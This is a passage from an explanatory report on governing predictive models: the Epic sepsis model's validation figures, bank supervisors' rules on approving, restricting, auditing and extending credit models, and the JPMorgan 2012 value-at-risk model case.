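Much of the gap arose because Epic and the researchers were trying to predict different things. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores produced after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had good evidence that the model could recognise cases clinicians were already recognising, but hospitals wanted earlier warnings.

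Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert level, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital should set the level for its own staff. That is a fair point about the number of false alarms, but it doesn't explain the 0.63. The area under the curve measures how well the model ranks patients across every possible alert level, so choosing a different level wouldn't change it.

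In a later study of the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues separated the uses more cleanly. They examined 77,582 stays and changed only which of the model's scores they counted. With every score up to discharge, the area under the curve was 0.87. With only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it was 0.62. When they also dropped scores from after clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment, it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so part of its success came from detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection. The 0.87 therefore greatly overstated how well the model worked as an early warning.

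The model's performance also varied across nine hospitals in a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. It was therefore least reliable in some of the hospitals that needed it most. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients.

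Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had all tuned it this way. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. Clinicians were already seeing the new alerts, which may have inflated the results by prompting the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis of sepsis. Even so, the improvement was large and appeared at every site. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

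Even after local tuning, scores were not interchangeable between health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or give its nurses too many alerts. The workload also depended on what the alerts were used for. Staff had to assess four to eight alerts for each real case when looking for patients who would develop sepsis at any point in their stay, but 21 to 35 when looking for sepsis within the next 12 hours.

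Even within one health system, a single performance figure can be misleading. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy of the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, hiding the scores from clinicians. The area under the curve was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard sepsis definitions they used. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of these patients were presumably easy to identify as low risk. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the area under the curve was only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. A hospital that wants the model mainly for its wards should plan around the lower figure.

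## Setting limits on use and detecting breaches

When there is little evidence to support a new use, the bank can still approve it with restrictions that keep possible losses small while it collects better evidence. It then needs a way to find out whether staff follow the restrictions.

### Restrictions that come with an approval

Reviewers at the bank that wants to use its credit card scorecard for car loans might cap the trial at 2,000 loans, the number needed to observe about 100 defaults at a 5% default rate. At $8,000 a default, the trial would cost $800,000 if 5% of borrowers defaulted and $4 million if 25% did. Without a cap, the lending team might make 10,000 loans before the results came in, and a 25% default rate would cost $20 million.

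An approval can also have an expiry date, which should be late enough for the outcomes to arrive. If the bank takes six months to make the 2,000 loans and each loan's outcome takes 18 months to arrive, the last results come in after 24 months. An approval that expires after 12 months comes up for renewal before any loan has a complete record, and the approvers will probably renew it on little new evidence.

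Reviewers can exclude groups for which they have no good evidence, such as self-employed borrowers. An exclusion works best when software can enforce it. If the application form records employment status, the software can block scoring for self-employed applicants. An exclusion for "borrowers with unstable incomes" would depend on each loan officer's judgement.

A bank can also adjust the model's outputs conservatively, for example by raising every predicted default rate by half. This helps if the model is poorly calibrated, but much less if it ranks borrowers poorly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/439* (2022), which sets out how supervisors assess capital models, warns against using a margin of conservatism instead of correcting the model. Supervisors also check that banks treat a borrower as riskier when its rating is over 12 months old, and that they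 increase this adjustment as the rating gets older.

Reviewers may also require a second model. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance only suggests that users supplement a model's output with "complementary analysis". In a stricter version, the bank would run a simple car-loan model alongside the card scorecard and send an application to an underwriter whenever the two gave conflicting results. The second model needs different data to be much use, because two models built from the same card accounts could easily give the same wrong answer.

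Restrictions matter most when a bank starts using a model before reviewers have finished validating it. In the urgent cases where the US agencies accept this, they expect the bank to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and to choose controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. They set no deadline for finishing the validation, so a bank would do well to set one itself and make the permission lapse on that date. If the permission continues until someone withdraws it, the team that wants the model loses nothing by delaying the validation.

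Someone also has to check that the conditions of a model's approval are met. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase was using a trading-risk model without having finished the work that reviewers had asked for when they approved it. The FDIC's October 2025 procedures prompt examiners to check whether a model with a "conditional pass" has specific conditions for its use, and to ask why any model that failed validation is still running.

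### Conditions, limitations, obligations and recommendations

The supervisor can impose its own restrictions on capital models. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2018) describes in its guide to inspections four instruments that it can attach to a decision on a bank's model. Its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) adds detail on how limitations end.

| Instrument | Effect on the bank | What ends it |
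|---|---|---|
| Condition | The permission has no legal effect until the bank makes a specific fix | The bank completes the fix |
| Limitation | The bank may not use the model for certain portfolios, or must change its parameters or the resulting capital requirement | Usually, the ECB's written confirmation that the bank has met the linked obligations |
| Obligation | The bank must make a fix by a deadline but can keep using the model | The bank proves that it has completed the fix |
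| Recommendation | None in law | Nothing has to; it has no binding deadline |

The ECB often pairs a limitation with an obligation. Suppose a bank has €2 billion of home loans with an average risk weight of 25%. Its risk-weighted assets are €500 million, and at a capital requirement of 8% it needs €40 million of capital. The ECB finds that the bank's model understates defaults, and the bank needs 18 months to rebuild it. If the ECB imposed only an obligation, the bank could hold too little capital throughout those 18 months. If it also imposes a limitation that adds 20% to the risk-weighted assets, the bank immediately needs €48 million. The extra €8 million also gives the bank a reason to finish early.

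Such delays are normal. The 2021 review led to limitations in 74% of decisions. Banks had 12 to 18 months to meet more than 40% of the obligations from that review, less than a year for a quarter of them, and more than 18 months for the rest.

A bank can't lift a limitation just because it believes it has fixed the problem. If it breaches a limitation, or can't show that it met an obligation on time, the ECB may reconsider the permission and revoke all or part of it. Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt (2026) report in *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* that the ECB has confirmed that its general guides, by contrast, are not binding and that departing from one should not by itself lead to supervisory action. "Do not use this model for leasing" would therefore be an enforceable restriction in a decision addressed to one bank, but only an expectation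 in a guide.

Loan officers don't normally read supervisory decisions, so the bank has to tell them about any restrictions on how a model may be used. In its guide to internal models, the ECB (2026) expects a bank's model register to show these restrictions. Where possible, the bank should also build them into the software that runs the model.

### The use test

European supervisors restrict the models that banks use to calculate capital, but they also require banks to use them widely. Under the "use test", such a model must also play an essential role in how the bank manages its own risks. The Basel Committee's *The IRB Use Test* (2006) quotes the international rule, which rejects rating systems designed only to qualify for the capital rules and used only to supply inputs to them.

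A bank gains from a low risk estimate when it calculates capital but can lose from the same estimate when it lends. For the €200,000 home loan described earlier, with a 20% loss on default, estimating the probability of default at 1% when it is really 2% cuts the required capital by about €2,250. If capital costs the bank 10% a year, it saves about €225 a year. But if the bank also uses the 1% estimate to set the interest rate, it allows for €400 of expected losses a year instead of €800. It then undercharges by €400 a year, which is more than it saves on capital.

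The discipline is weaker than this example suggests, because pricing isn't one of the compulsory uses. The European Commission requires supervisors to check that the estimates play an important role in approving and renewing loans, setting lending policies and monitoring borrowers. Supervisors consider pricing only where the bank uses the estimates for it.

The use test applies even before the supervisor gives permission. A bank must show that it has used a broadly compliant rating system in its lending and risk management for at least three years, with monitoring, validation and audit reports to prove it. Other rules instead restrict where a bank can use its models. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014), as first adopted, a bank generally needed prior approval to extend a capital model to another business unit, even for the same type of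 product.

The use test and the approval rules are mostly compatible. The use test encourages a bank to use its model for more decisions about borrowers the model already covers, while the approval rules limit which borrowers and products the model may cover when the bank calculates capital. For example, a bank with permission for a model of ordinary home loans should use it to approve and monitor those loans, but needs further permission to calculate capital for loans to landlords with it.

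Each added decision can still require a different estimate. The Basel Committee gave the example of pricing, which depends on risk over the whole life of a loan, whereas capital calculations use the probability of default within one year. Banks may therefore use different figures internally if they document and justify the differences. According to the ECB, they can change the time horizon, for instance, or remove a conservative add-on. But banks can abuse this flexibility. In the home-loan example, a bank that used 1% for capital and 2% for pricing would keep the €225 saving and avoid the €400 loss. Supervisors therefore have to check why the figures differ as well as whether the bank has documented the difference.

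If a bank wants to extend its permission to borrowers who differ significantly from those it already covers, it needs a three-year record for them too. During those years, it can use the model for lending decisions while calculating capital from the standard table. For similar borrowers, its existing experience may be enough. *The Use Test for Internal Ratings-Based Approaches under Basel II* (2006), from Hong Kong's supervisor, the HKMA, also took a gradual approach by allowing banks to widen their internal use in phases.

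The three years are a long trial before the model can reduce the bank's capital. During that time, protecting borrowers and the bank from bad lending decisions depends on the bank's own validation and limits.

### Finding use outside the limits

The Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE) has some of the most specific rules on detecting misuse. Under its *Model Usage* standards, a bank must record in advance who will use a model, how often, where its inputs come from and where its outputs go. It must then produce indicators that compare actual use with these expectations. If they differ, the bank must document the deviation and promptly return to the intended use, rather than simply update its records to match the actual use.

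A common and easy check is attestation, in which each model's owner periodically signs a statement that the model's use hasn't changed. But the owner may have to report their own breach, for example if the head of card lending owns the scorecard and extended it to car loans. An honest owner may also sign a false statement unknowingly, for example if the loss-forecasting team takes the card scores from a shared database without telling them. The CBUAE makes owners responsible for reporting misuse by others even when they have little control over it, but they can't report misuse they don't know about.

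An owner can answer "Do you comply with the approved use?" without checking anything, but has to look at records if asked to list every team that received scores in the past quarter. An auditor can also compare that list with the system's own data.

Access controls limit who can run a model, and usage logs record who did. If a bank received 5,900 card applications in September but the log shows 7,300 requests for scores, the bank would need to investigate the extra 1,400. They might be repeat requests, or another team might be using the scorecard. Logs are weaker evidence of what a score was used for. If an authorised underwriter looks up a customer's card score and passes it to a colleague in car lending, the log shows an ordinary request. For a language model, a useful log would also have to record what the user asked it to do.

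Controls on the use of a model are separate from controls on changes to it. The FDIC's procedures cover who can alter a model and whether the bank logs the alterations. A bank could control and log every change and still not know who was using the unchanged model.

Another method is to trace the model's outputs through the bank's databases, reports and other models. This should reveal the loss forecast that uses card scores labelled "application data", provided someone checks where the data came from and doesn't just search for the word "score". The trail is likely to end when an analyst copies the scores into a spreadsheet. Tracing also can't show how people use a score they see on screen, such as to set a credit limit.

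Reviewers can also check who the model is scoring. The ECB expects validation to include checks that a model's range of application matches the approved one. For models that predict default, reviewers compare the characteristics of current borrowers with those of the approved population. If the bank approved a scorecard for people with at least two years of credit history and a fifth of the people it now scores have less, someone has extended the use, regardless of the attestation. This comparison won't detect a bank using the model for a new type of decision about the same borrowers.

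### What override rates reveal

An override occurs when someone replaces a model's input or output with their own judgement. The ECB expects banks to cap overrides, for example by limiting how many grades an employee can raise a rating and what share of ratings employees can change. It wants tighter limits on upgrades than on downgrades, because lenders have a reason to make borrowers look safer. Banks also have to check whether the overrides made the ratings more accurate.

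A high override rate may mean that the model is weak or that the bank is using it for borrowers it doesn't suit. Under the CBUAE's standards, a bank must recalibrate or replace a model if staff often override it by large amounts. The CBUAE also forbids banks from ignoring an approved model's outputs because they don't meet commercial expectations.

A falling override rate also deserves attention, such as when the prime card underwriters began declining nearly all of the lowest-scoring applicants. Unless the applicants have become weaker, the fall is one of the few signs that underwriters are relying more on the score. The bank loses this sign once it automates the decision, because nobody is left to override the score.

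Override figures also leave out some departures from the approved process. If a lender leaves the rating alone but approves a loan that the bank's policy would reject for that rating, the ECB doesn't count this as an override, but it still expects the bank to document and report it. Secret use of a model won't appear in the figures either.

### Internal audit and inspection

Internal auditors work independently of the people who build, validate and use a model. Under the EU rules, they must review all of a bank's rating systems at least once a year. The ECB lets them meet this requirement with an annual risk assessment, followed by a thorough audit of areas that look risky. Other areas need a thorough audit at least every three years, so a breach in an area that seems safe could go undetected for years.

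The US agencies generally see the auditors' role as evaluating whether model risk management is rigorous and whether staff follow the policies, without repeating the validation. This division of work is sensible, but it can lead to a superficial audit. Confirming that every owner signed an attestation doesn't show how a model is used, so the auditor has to examine some of the decisions made with it.

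Supervisors can also look for breaches. ECB inspectors interview staff, examine samples of loans and have read-only access to the bank's systems. In a walk-through, they check whether the bank follows the process it has described, for example by tracing one application from the form to the decision. Inspectors are less likely to share the bank's assumptions, but they visit only occasionally and look only at what is within the inspection's scope. They also notify the bank beforehand, so a team could stop a breach before the inspectors arrive, although old logs and loan files might still reveal it.

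### How many models to audit

Auditors at a large bank can't examine every model, so they have to decide how many to sample. Suppose the bank is misusing 2% of its models. Each model that the auditors draw at random has a 98% chance of being used properly, and the chance that a sample of n models contains no misuse is about 0.98ⁿ. To have at least a 95% chance of finding a case, they need

1 − 0.98ⁿ ≥ 0.95, or n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3.

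They therefore need to sample 149 models. This assumes a large inventory, in which removing a few models hardly changes the proportions. In an inventory of 1,000 models with 20 cases of misuse, a sample of 138 would be enough.

It also assumes that the auditors recognise misuse whenever they see it. If they catch only half the cases, perhaps because they read the documents without checking how staff use the outputs, only 1% of models will produce a finding. They would need a sample of 299, so checking each model more carefully could save a lot of work.

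Auditors can also reduce the sample by looking where misuse is more likely. Suppose a bank has 5,000 models in its inventory and is misusing 100 of them. The auditors flag 1,000 models with warning signs, such as unexplained requests in the usage log or a change in the borrowers being scored.

| | Flagged models | Other models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Misused | 80 | 20 | 100 |
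| Rate of misuse | 8% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding a case | 36 | 598 | 149 |

If the auditors sample only flagged models, they need to sample 36 models instead of 149. Or they could keep the sample at 149, made up of 109 flagged models and 40 others. They would then expect to find about nine cases, compared with three in a purely random sample.

Targeting flagged models reduces the number of reviews needed only if the warning signs predict misuse. If flagged models were no more likely to be misused than the rest, a sample of 36 would have only a 52% chance of including a misused model. The bank's risk tiers may be a poor guide, because a model whose use has spread without a record, like the one for bicycle loans, can still be in the bottom tier. This is a good reason to include some unflagged models in the sample, even though most will be fine.

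Auditors who sample by risk also have to weight each group by its share of the inventory when they estimate the overall rate of misuse. Nine cases in 149 models is about 6%, but the bank is misusing only 2% of its inventory (20% × 8% + 80% × 0.5% = 2%).

None of these samples can include a model that is missing from the inventory. The FDIC's examiners look for such models separately. An internal auditor could look for them by sampling decisions instead of models, for instance by picking 149 recent loans and asking which scores, spreadsheets and rules influenced each one. This takes longer per case, but it can uncover an unregistered tool or an approved scorecard in use in a department where nobody expected it.

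## Approving a new use or a changed model

When a bank finds its staff using a model outside the approved limits, it has to stop them or approve the wider use. It faces a similar decision when developers change a model, even if its use stays the same, because the old test results describe the old version. In both cases, the bank needs to know how much checking is enough and who can refuse approval.

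### US guidance on extensions

Supervisors take no part in this decision for most models at US banks. Under the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, banks checked whether a model worked for an extended use as part of ongoing monitoring, so a bank could have started making car loans with its credit card scorecard and verified the scorecard afterwards. In 2026, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies softened the duty to check to "considering additional analysis" and advised banks to review their existing controls. That advice is useful because existing controls may not work for the new use. For example, an alert for card customers who use more than 90% of their credit limit will never go off for a car loan.

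The agencies don't say who must approve an extension, or how large one has to be before the lending team needs permission. This flexibility suits small extensions, but it lets a bank under commercial pressure decide how much analysis to do. The agencies do describe "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing to force a change. For the car loans, that means a reviewer outside the lending team who can refuse the extension.

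### The three European categories

European banks have much less discretion over the models they use to calculate capital. The European Commission sorts every change or extension of a credit model into one of three categories, using lists of specific changes and tests of how far risk-weighted assets would fall.

| Category | Size test | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A fall of at least 1.5% in the whole group's credit risk-weighted assets, or at least 15% in the model's own | Wait for the supervisor's permission |
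| Prior notice | A fall of at least 5% in the model's own risk-weighted assets | Notify the supervisor at least two months before the change |
| Later notice | Any other change | Report it afterwards, at least once a year |

A change on the approval list needs approval even if it has no effect on capital. The list includes a new definition of default and a new approach to grading borrowers. If a bank is unsure which category applies, it must choose the stricter one.

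Suppose a bank has €100 billion of credit risk-weighted assets, of which €8 billion come from its home-loan model. A change to the model cuts the €8 billion to €7 billion, which lowers the bank's total by 1% and the model's by 12.5%. The reduction reaches neither threshold for requiring approval, but it exceeds the 5% threshold for prior notice. The bank must therefore give two months' notice, unless the change is on the list of changes that need approval. With a capital requirement of 8%, it can then hold €80 million less capital.

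The category would differ for a larger or smaller effect, again assuming that the change is on neither list.

| Model's risk-weighted assets after the change | Fall for the bank | Fall for the model | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| €9.0 billion | None | None | Later notice |
| €7.7 billion | 0.3% | 3.75% | Later notice |
| €7.0 billion | 1.0% | 12.5% | Prior notice |
| €6.7 billion | 1.3% | 16.25% | Approval |

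Only decreases count in the size tests, because supervisors mainly worry about banks holding too little capital. The tests are a poor guide to whether the new version is any good. A version that raised the total to €9 billion could rank borrowers worse than the old one. Another could understate the risk of flats and overstate the risk of houses without changing the total.

The lists are meant to catch such changes, and they seem to account for most of the changes classed as material. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical standards for EU banking law, considered relying on the size tests alone. In its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), the EBA estimated that this would have cut the number of changes classed as material over the previous three years by about 70%. It rejected the idea, partly because the effect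 of a fundamental change may appear only at a different stage of the business cycle.

### Extending the same model to a new product

Suppose the bank leaves the home-loan model as it is but wants to use it for loans to landlords. Under the Commission's rules, extending a model to a new type of product or borrower needs approval unless the bank can prove that the data used to build the model represent the new loans, and that the borrowers and lending standards behind its estimates are comparable to the new ones. If it can, and the fall in risk-weighted assets is small enough, it only has to give two months' notice. The American and European rules both call for some analysis of the new use, but in Europe a bank that can't produce convincing evidence has to wait for permission.

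Under a draft the EBA published on 30 March 2026, a bank that proves its data are representative could extend a model to another business unit without the approval it now needs. The draft would also add a size test for extensions, requiring approval if the new loans' risk-weighted assets equalled at least 15% of those the model already covered, however good the evidence. The EBA reasoned that the harm from poor performance on new loans grows with the size of the extension. The draft becomes law only if the Commission endorses it.

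Suppose the landlord loans have risk-weighted assets of €2 billion under the standard table and €1.5 billion under the home-loan model. The €1.5 billion is 18.75% of the existing €8 billion, so the bank would need approval. But the €1.5 billion comes from the model whose suitability is in doubt. If the model badly underestimated the risk of lending to landlords and produced €1.1 billion, the ratio would be 13.75%, below the threshold. The separate 1.5% test wouldn't require approval either, because risk-weighted assets would fall by €0.9 billion, only 0.9% of the bank's total. Using the standard-table figure of €2 billion in the ratio would avoid this problem.

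Under the draft, a model's population can also change without the change counting as an extension. The EBA doesn't count new lending as an extension if the bank makes the loans itself and the model already covers that type of exposure, and it told respondents that the same principle applies to new products. This makes sense for a home loan with a slightly different fixed-rate period. But a bank could also launch a home loan available only through an app, attract much younger borrowers than those in its data, and might reasonably conclude that it hadn't extended the model's use.

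The European categories deal mainly with which loans a model covers and how it works, and much less with the decisions the bank makes with it. The one relevant item in the Commission's current list requires a bank to give two months' notice if it starts using estimates for internal business purposes that differ from the ones it uses for capital. The EBA's draft drops this from the list of changes that need prior notice. Both versions require notice of changes to the rules for overrides. A bank that barred its underwriters from overruling the model would therefore normally have to tell its supervisor first, but it would have nothing to report if the underwriters stopped overruling the model on their own.

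### The cost of waiting

Banks supervised by the ECB told the EBA that approval had sometimes taken several years. During that time, a bank may have to keep using a model it knows is worse, even when the new version fixes a fault the ECB itself found. Zawya's *ECB to speed up approval of banks capital risk model changes* adds that banks may have to run the old and new models in parallel for long periods.

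Supervisors lose time as well. The ECB carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025, and requests from banks triggered more than 90% of them (ECB, 2026). The EBA concluded that these requests were leaving supervisors too little capacity to investigate the models that worried them.

Delay can also affect which model a bank chooses to build. Suppose the developers of the home-loan model have two new versions. The first cuts risk-weighted assets from €8 billion to €7 billion and needs only notice. The second is more accurate and cuts them to €6.6 billion, but needs approval, which takes two years. If capital costs the bank 10% a year, the first version saves €8 million a year and the second €11.2 million. By the time the second is approved, the first has been in use for 22 months and has saved about €14.7 million. The second would need about four and a half more years to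 catch up. A manager who expects to change jobs before then will probably choose the less accurate version.

In March 2026, the ECB announced that on 1 October it would start letting banks use materially changed or extended credit models shortly after they submitted a complete application. It would investigate later where it saw higher risks. The bank's internal control function must first credibly confirm that the model complies with the rules. In sensitive cases, the ECB can still make the bank wait for an inspection.

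The ECB also limited how much capital a bank could save before an inspection. For a changed model, risk weights can't fall below 98% of their current level. The version that cuts €8 billion to €6.6 billion would count as €7.84 billion at first, saving the bank €12.8 million of capital instead of €112 million. For an extended model, risk weights can't fall at all, so the landlord loans would still count as €2 billion. The bank can use its model sooner, and it gains little or nothing in capital if the model is too optimistic.

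The floors apply only to changes that need approval, so banks still have a reason to stay below the approval threshold. The version that needs only notice would save the full €80 million after two months, unless the supervisor used that time to object and reclassify the change as material.

The ECB's approach also relies more on the bank's own validators, since the bank may use the model for some time based only on their assessment. The EBA's draft would make it easier to relax the validators' tests. Banks currently need approval for changes to validation that alter their judgement of a model's accuracy. Under the draft, a bank could drop a test or lower a pass mark after giving notice. The EBA expects supervisors to find problems in their annual reviews, but by then a bank might have used the weaker test to confirm a new model.

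### Splitting and combining changes

A bank can also try to avoid approval by making a large change in small steps. The cut from €8 billion to €6.6 billion is 17.5%. In two steps of €0.7 billion, the cuts would be 8.75% and 9.6%, and the bank would only need to give notice. In five steps of €0.28 billion, each cut would be less than 5%, and the bank could report them all afterwards.

The Commission forbids banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones, but its 2014 regulation doesn't define when several changes count as one. Developers often have good reasons to work in stages. They might change how the model treats one kind of collateral and check the results before moving on to the next. The EBA's draft is clearer because it would count changes of the same nature as one change, and would do the same for different changes that the bank makes at the same time.

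As an exception, a bank could split a change that takes more than a year to carry out and test each part separately against the thresholds. Splitting would have to make the work more effective and efficient, and the bank would have to notify the supervisor of its plan. The supervisor would then see the whole plan, but a bank close to the 15% threshold would still have a reason to schedule 13 months of work instead of 11.

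The EBA would also have banks assess a change separately for each model it affects. Suppose the bank changes how it treats collateral in three models, each with €8 billion of risk-weighted assets, and those assets fall by €0.9 billion in each model. No model would reach the thresholds of 15% of its own total or 1.5% of the bank's. Together, the three falls would come to 2.7% of the bank's total and reduce its required capital by €216 million. The EBA chose this method partly because it is simpler for banks, and because a change can be material for one model and trivial for another. A supervisor could still find the combined effect, but it would have to add up the notices itself.

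Combining changes can also hide a cut that would need approval on its own. Suppose a model produces €8 billion of risk-weighted assets, and one change cuts them by €1.3 billion while another raises them by €0.3 billion. The net fall of 12.5% doesn't need approval, although the first change alone, a fall of 16.25%, would have. The EBA's draft addresses this by requiring banks to report the effect of each change separately. But under both the current rules and the draft, a bank that only has to notify the supervisor doesn't have to enclose its validation report. The supervisor may have to ask for the report to find out whether the €1.3 billion cut was justified.

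### JPMorgan Chase's new value-at-risk model

Formal approval rules don't help much if the people applying them need a particular answer badly. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, replaced a model while the old one was producing unwelcome results. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) gives a detailed account, for which the staff collected nearly 90,000 documents. Four former London employees central to the events declined to be interviewed, so the staff relied on their emails, recorded phone calls and summaries of the bank's own interviews.

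The bank's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. It also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. The net face value of these trades grew from $4 billion to $51 billion in 2011. That December, the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets. The usual way to do this was to sell some of the riskier positions, but in January 2012 the traders began buying new positions that were supposed to offset the old ones, and the portfolio grew.

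One of the limits on the office's trading used value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day when markets are behaving normally. At a 95% confidence level, a VaR of $95 million means the bank expects to lose more than $95 million on about one trading day in 20, but it doesn't measure how much more.

The office's VaR limit was $95 million. In January the office exceeded it and pushed the whole bank over its own limit for four days, which the bank reported to its chief executive, Jamie Dimon. Analysts had concluded that the existing VaR model overstated the risk. The bank hurriedly adopted a replacement while the office was still over its limit, and put it into use on 27 January. The office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which brought it back under the limit.

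The bank didn't lower the limit to match. If the new model gave half the old figure for the same trades, a VaR of $95 million on it corresponded to about $190 million on the old one, so the office could take roughly twice as much risk before anyone had to report a breach. Over the first quarter, the traders tripled the portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion.

### How the model got through review

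JPMorgan's Model Review Group examined the new VaR model and noticed that staff calculated the results by hand in spreadsheets, which it called "error prone" and "not easily scalable". It approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the calculation at the time of approval. According to the bank's task force, which reported in January 2013, the reviewers had no basis for thinking the office could do this in time. The office never automated the calculation, and neither the reviewers nor the office's risk managers checked whether it had.

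Patrick Hagan designed and ran the model, and he reported to the trading side of the business. He told the Subcommittee that the bank never gave him enough money to build a database. Every trading day he typed data into several spreadsheets, often for hours, and he didn't notice until April or May that the results were wrong. The model also contained a component he had designed that the reviewers had never tested or approved.

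The calculations also contained errors. The task force found that one probably halved the model's estimate of volatility, which is how much prices move. VaR generally rises and falls with volatility, so this error alone could have cut VaR by about half for the positions it affected. The drop from $132 million to $66 million may therefore have come largely from a mistake, though the published findings don't show how much of it did.

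The Subcommittee concluded that the bank should have obtained approval for the new model from the OCC, its main supervisor, and didn't. The bank did tell the OCC in January, in routine notices, that it was introducing a new VaR model that would greatly reduce the portfolio's measured risk. The OCC didn't ask why, or how the office had halved its risk figure overnight. The OCC's head capital markets examiner later examined the model and called the way the bank had implemented it "absolutely unacceptable".

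European rules would have required approval in the same situation. The size tests that the Commission added in 2015 for models of trading losses count rises as well as falls. Broadly, a change needs approval if it moves the model's main risk figure by 10% or more at any point during a comparison of the old and new versions lasting up to 15 business days. A change that halves the figure is far over that threshold. Banks need only give notice of smaller changes. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation on RTS specifying the conditions for assessing the materiality* (2025) describes a newer standard that sets the notice period at four weeks for what EU law calls alternative internal models. But JPMorgan already needed permission, so a clearer threshold might not have made any difference unless someone at the OCC read the notices and asked questions.

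### How much the new model mattered

The office reported losses of $719 million on the trades for the first quarter, which it had understated by valuing its positions too favourably. The losses reached $2 billion in May, $4.4 billion by the end of June and at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year. On 10 May, the bank withdrew the new VaR model and returned to the old one.

The approval of one model was only part of the problem. The office breached all five of its types of risk limit in the first quarter, and between January and April it breached its limits and warning levels more than 330 times. The bank generally ignored the breaches or raised the limit. If the old VaR model had stayed in place, managers might well have ignored any breaches it showed too.

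The traders also tried to change a second measure, which estimated the portfolio's worst likely loss over a year of severe market stress and affected how much capital the bank needed. It rose from about $2 billion in early January to $6.3 billion on 22 February, and a risk manager in the office told a trading head that the new numbers looked "like garbage". In March, the head of the London office wrote, "We need to win on the methodology". The traders had a strong financial reason to want a different method. One of them had estimated in January that shrinking the portfolio would cost $590 million if the bank used its standard model, but perhaps as little as $100 million under the office's own.

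This time the request went to a bank-wide team that ran the model for everyone. Its head replied that his team hadn't changed the model, and that the office's positions had grown by $33 billion, which fully explained the latest increase. That is a good example of effective challenge, but it achieved little. The office's managers disputed the explanation, and the traders made enormous purchases later in March. (The final loss was close to the $6.3 billion estimate, but that was partly chance, because the measure described a bad scenario and wasn't a forecast.)

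### The bank's explanation

JPMorgan told the Subcommittee that the portfolio was meant to protect it against losses elsewhere in its business, and that the new VaR model had replaced an overly conservative one. The bank later concluded that it had implemented the new model badly. Dimon told senators that the portfolio had "morphed into something" that created new risks instead of protecting the bank. The task force criticised both the reviewers and the office.

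The Subcommittee's staff went further and concluded that the bank had manipulated its models to play down risk. They also found it suspicious that JPMorgan introduced another VaR model later in 2012, which reduced the bank-wide figure by about 20%. That reduction isn't strong evidence on its own, because if a model overstates risk, a better one will produce lower figures. The only way to tell whether the new model is better is to compare its predictions with the losses that follow. The evidence about January is much stronger because of the timing. The office needed a lower number to end a breach, and the bank approved a model that produced one without first fixing the problems its own reviewers had recorded.

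The bank's approval process failed because the people who wanted the new VaR model were in a hurry and nobody with the standing to refuse did so. This was not a typical case of scope creep, since the office developed the model for its own portfolio of credit derivatives and used it for the purpose the bank had approved. The bank also had a limit, a review group, a list of work to finish and a supervisor that received regular reports.

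A few fairly simple rules would have made this harder. The bank could have refused to replace a model while the unit requesting the change was in breach of a limit based on that model. It could also have recalculated the limit whenever it changed the model. The new limit would have been $47.5 million, half the old one, and the office would still have been in breach at $66 million. With a floor like the ECB's, if the new model could have reduced VaR by only 2% before a full inspection, the office would have reported about $129 million and also been in breach.

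Running both models for a few months would also have helped, because managers would have seen the old model's figure climb further above the limit each time the traders added to the portfolio. European banks complain about the cost of running two models, and the ECB wants to spare them that cost while they wait for its review. For most changes, the saving is probably worth it. But when a new model sharply reduces a risk figure that its users want to reduce, a bank should keep the old one running for a while.

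## How well bank regimes have worked

A regime for keeping models within their validated uses succeeds if banks have few unapproved uses, find them early and spend a tolerable amount doing so. Outsiders can't measure the first two directly, because supervisors keep most of their findings about individual banks confidential. Nobody records the losses a bank avoids by preventing misuse, such as when a reviewer talks a lending team out of using the credit card scorecard for car loans. Large banks in the US, the EU and the UK have also all worked under some form of model supervision for well over a decade, so there is no good comparison group.

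Even a full count of known breaches would be hard to interpret. Suppose one bank is misusing 40 of its models and finds four of them, while another is misusing ten and finds eight. The second bank reports twice as many breaches, even though it misuses a quarter as many models, because it is much better at finding them. Similarly, a fall in reported breaches across a country could mean that banks had become more careful or that they had stopped looking for misuse.

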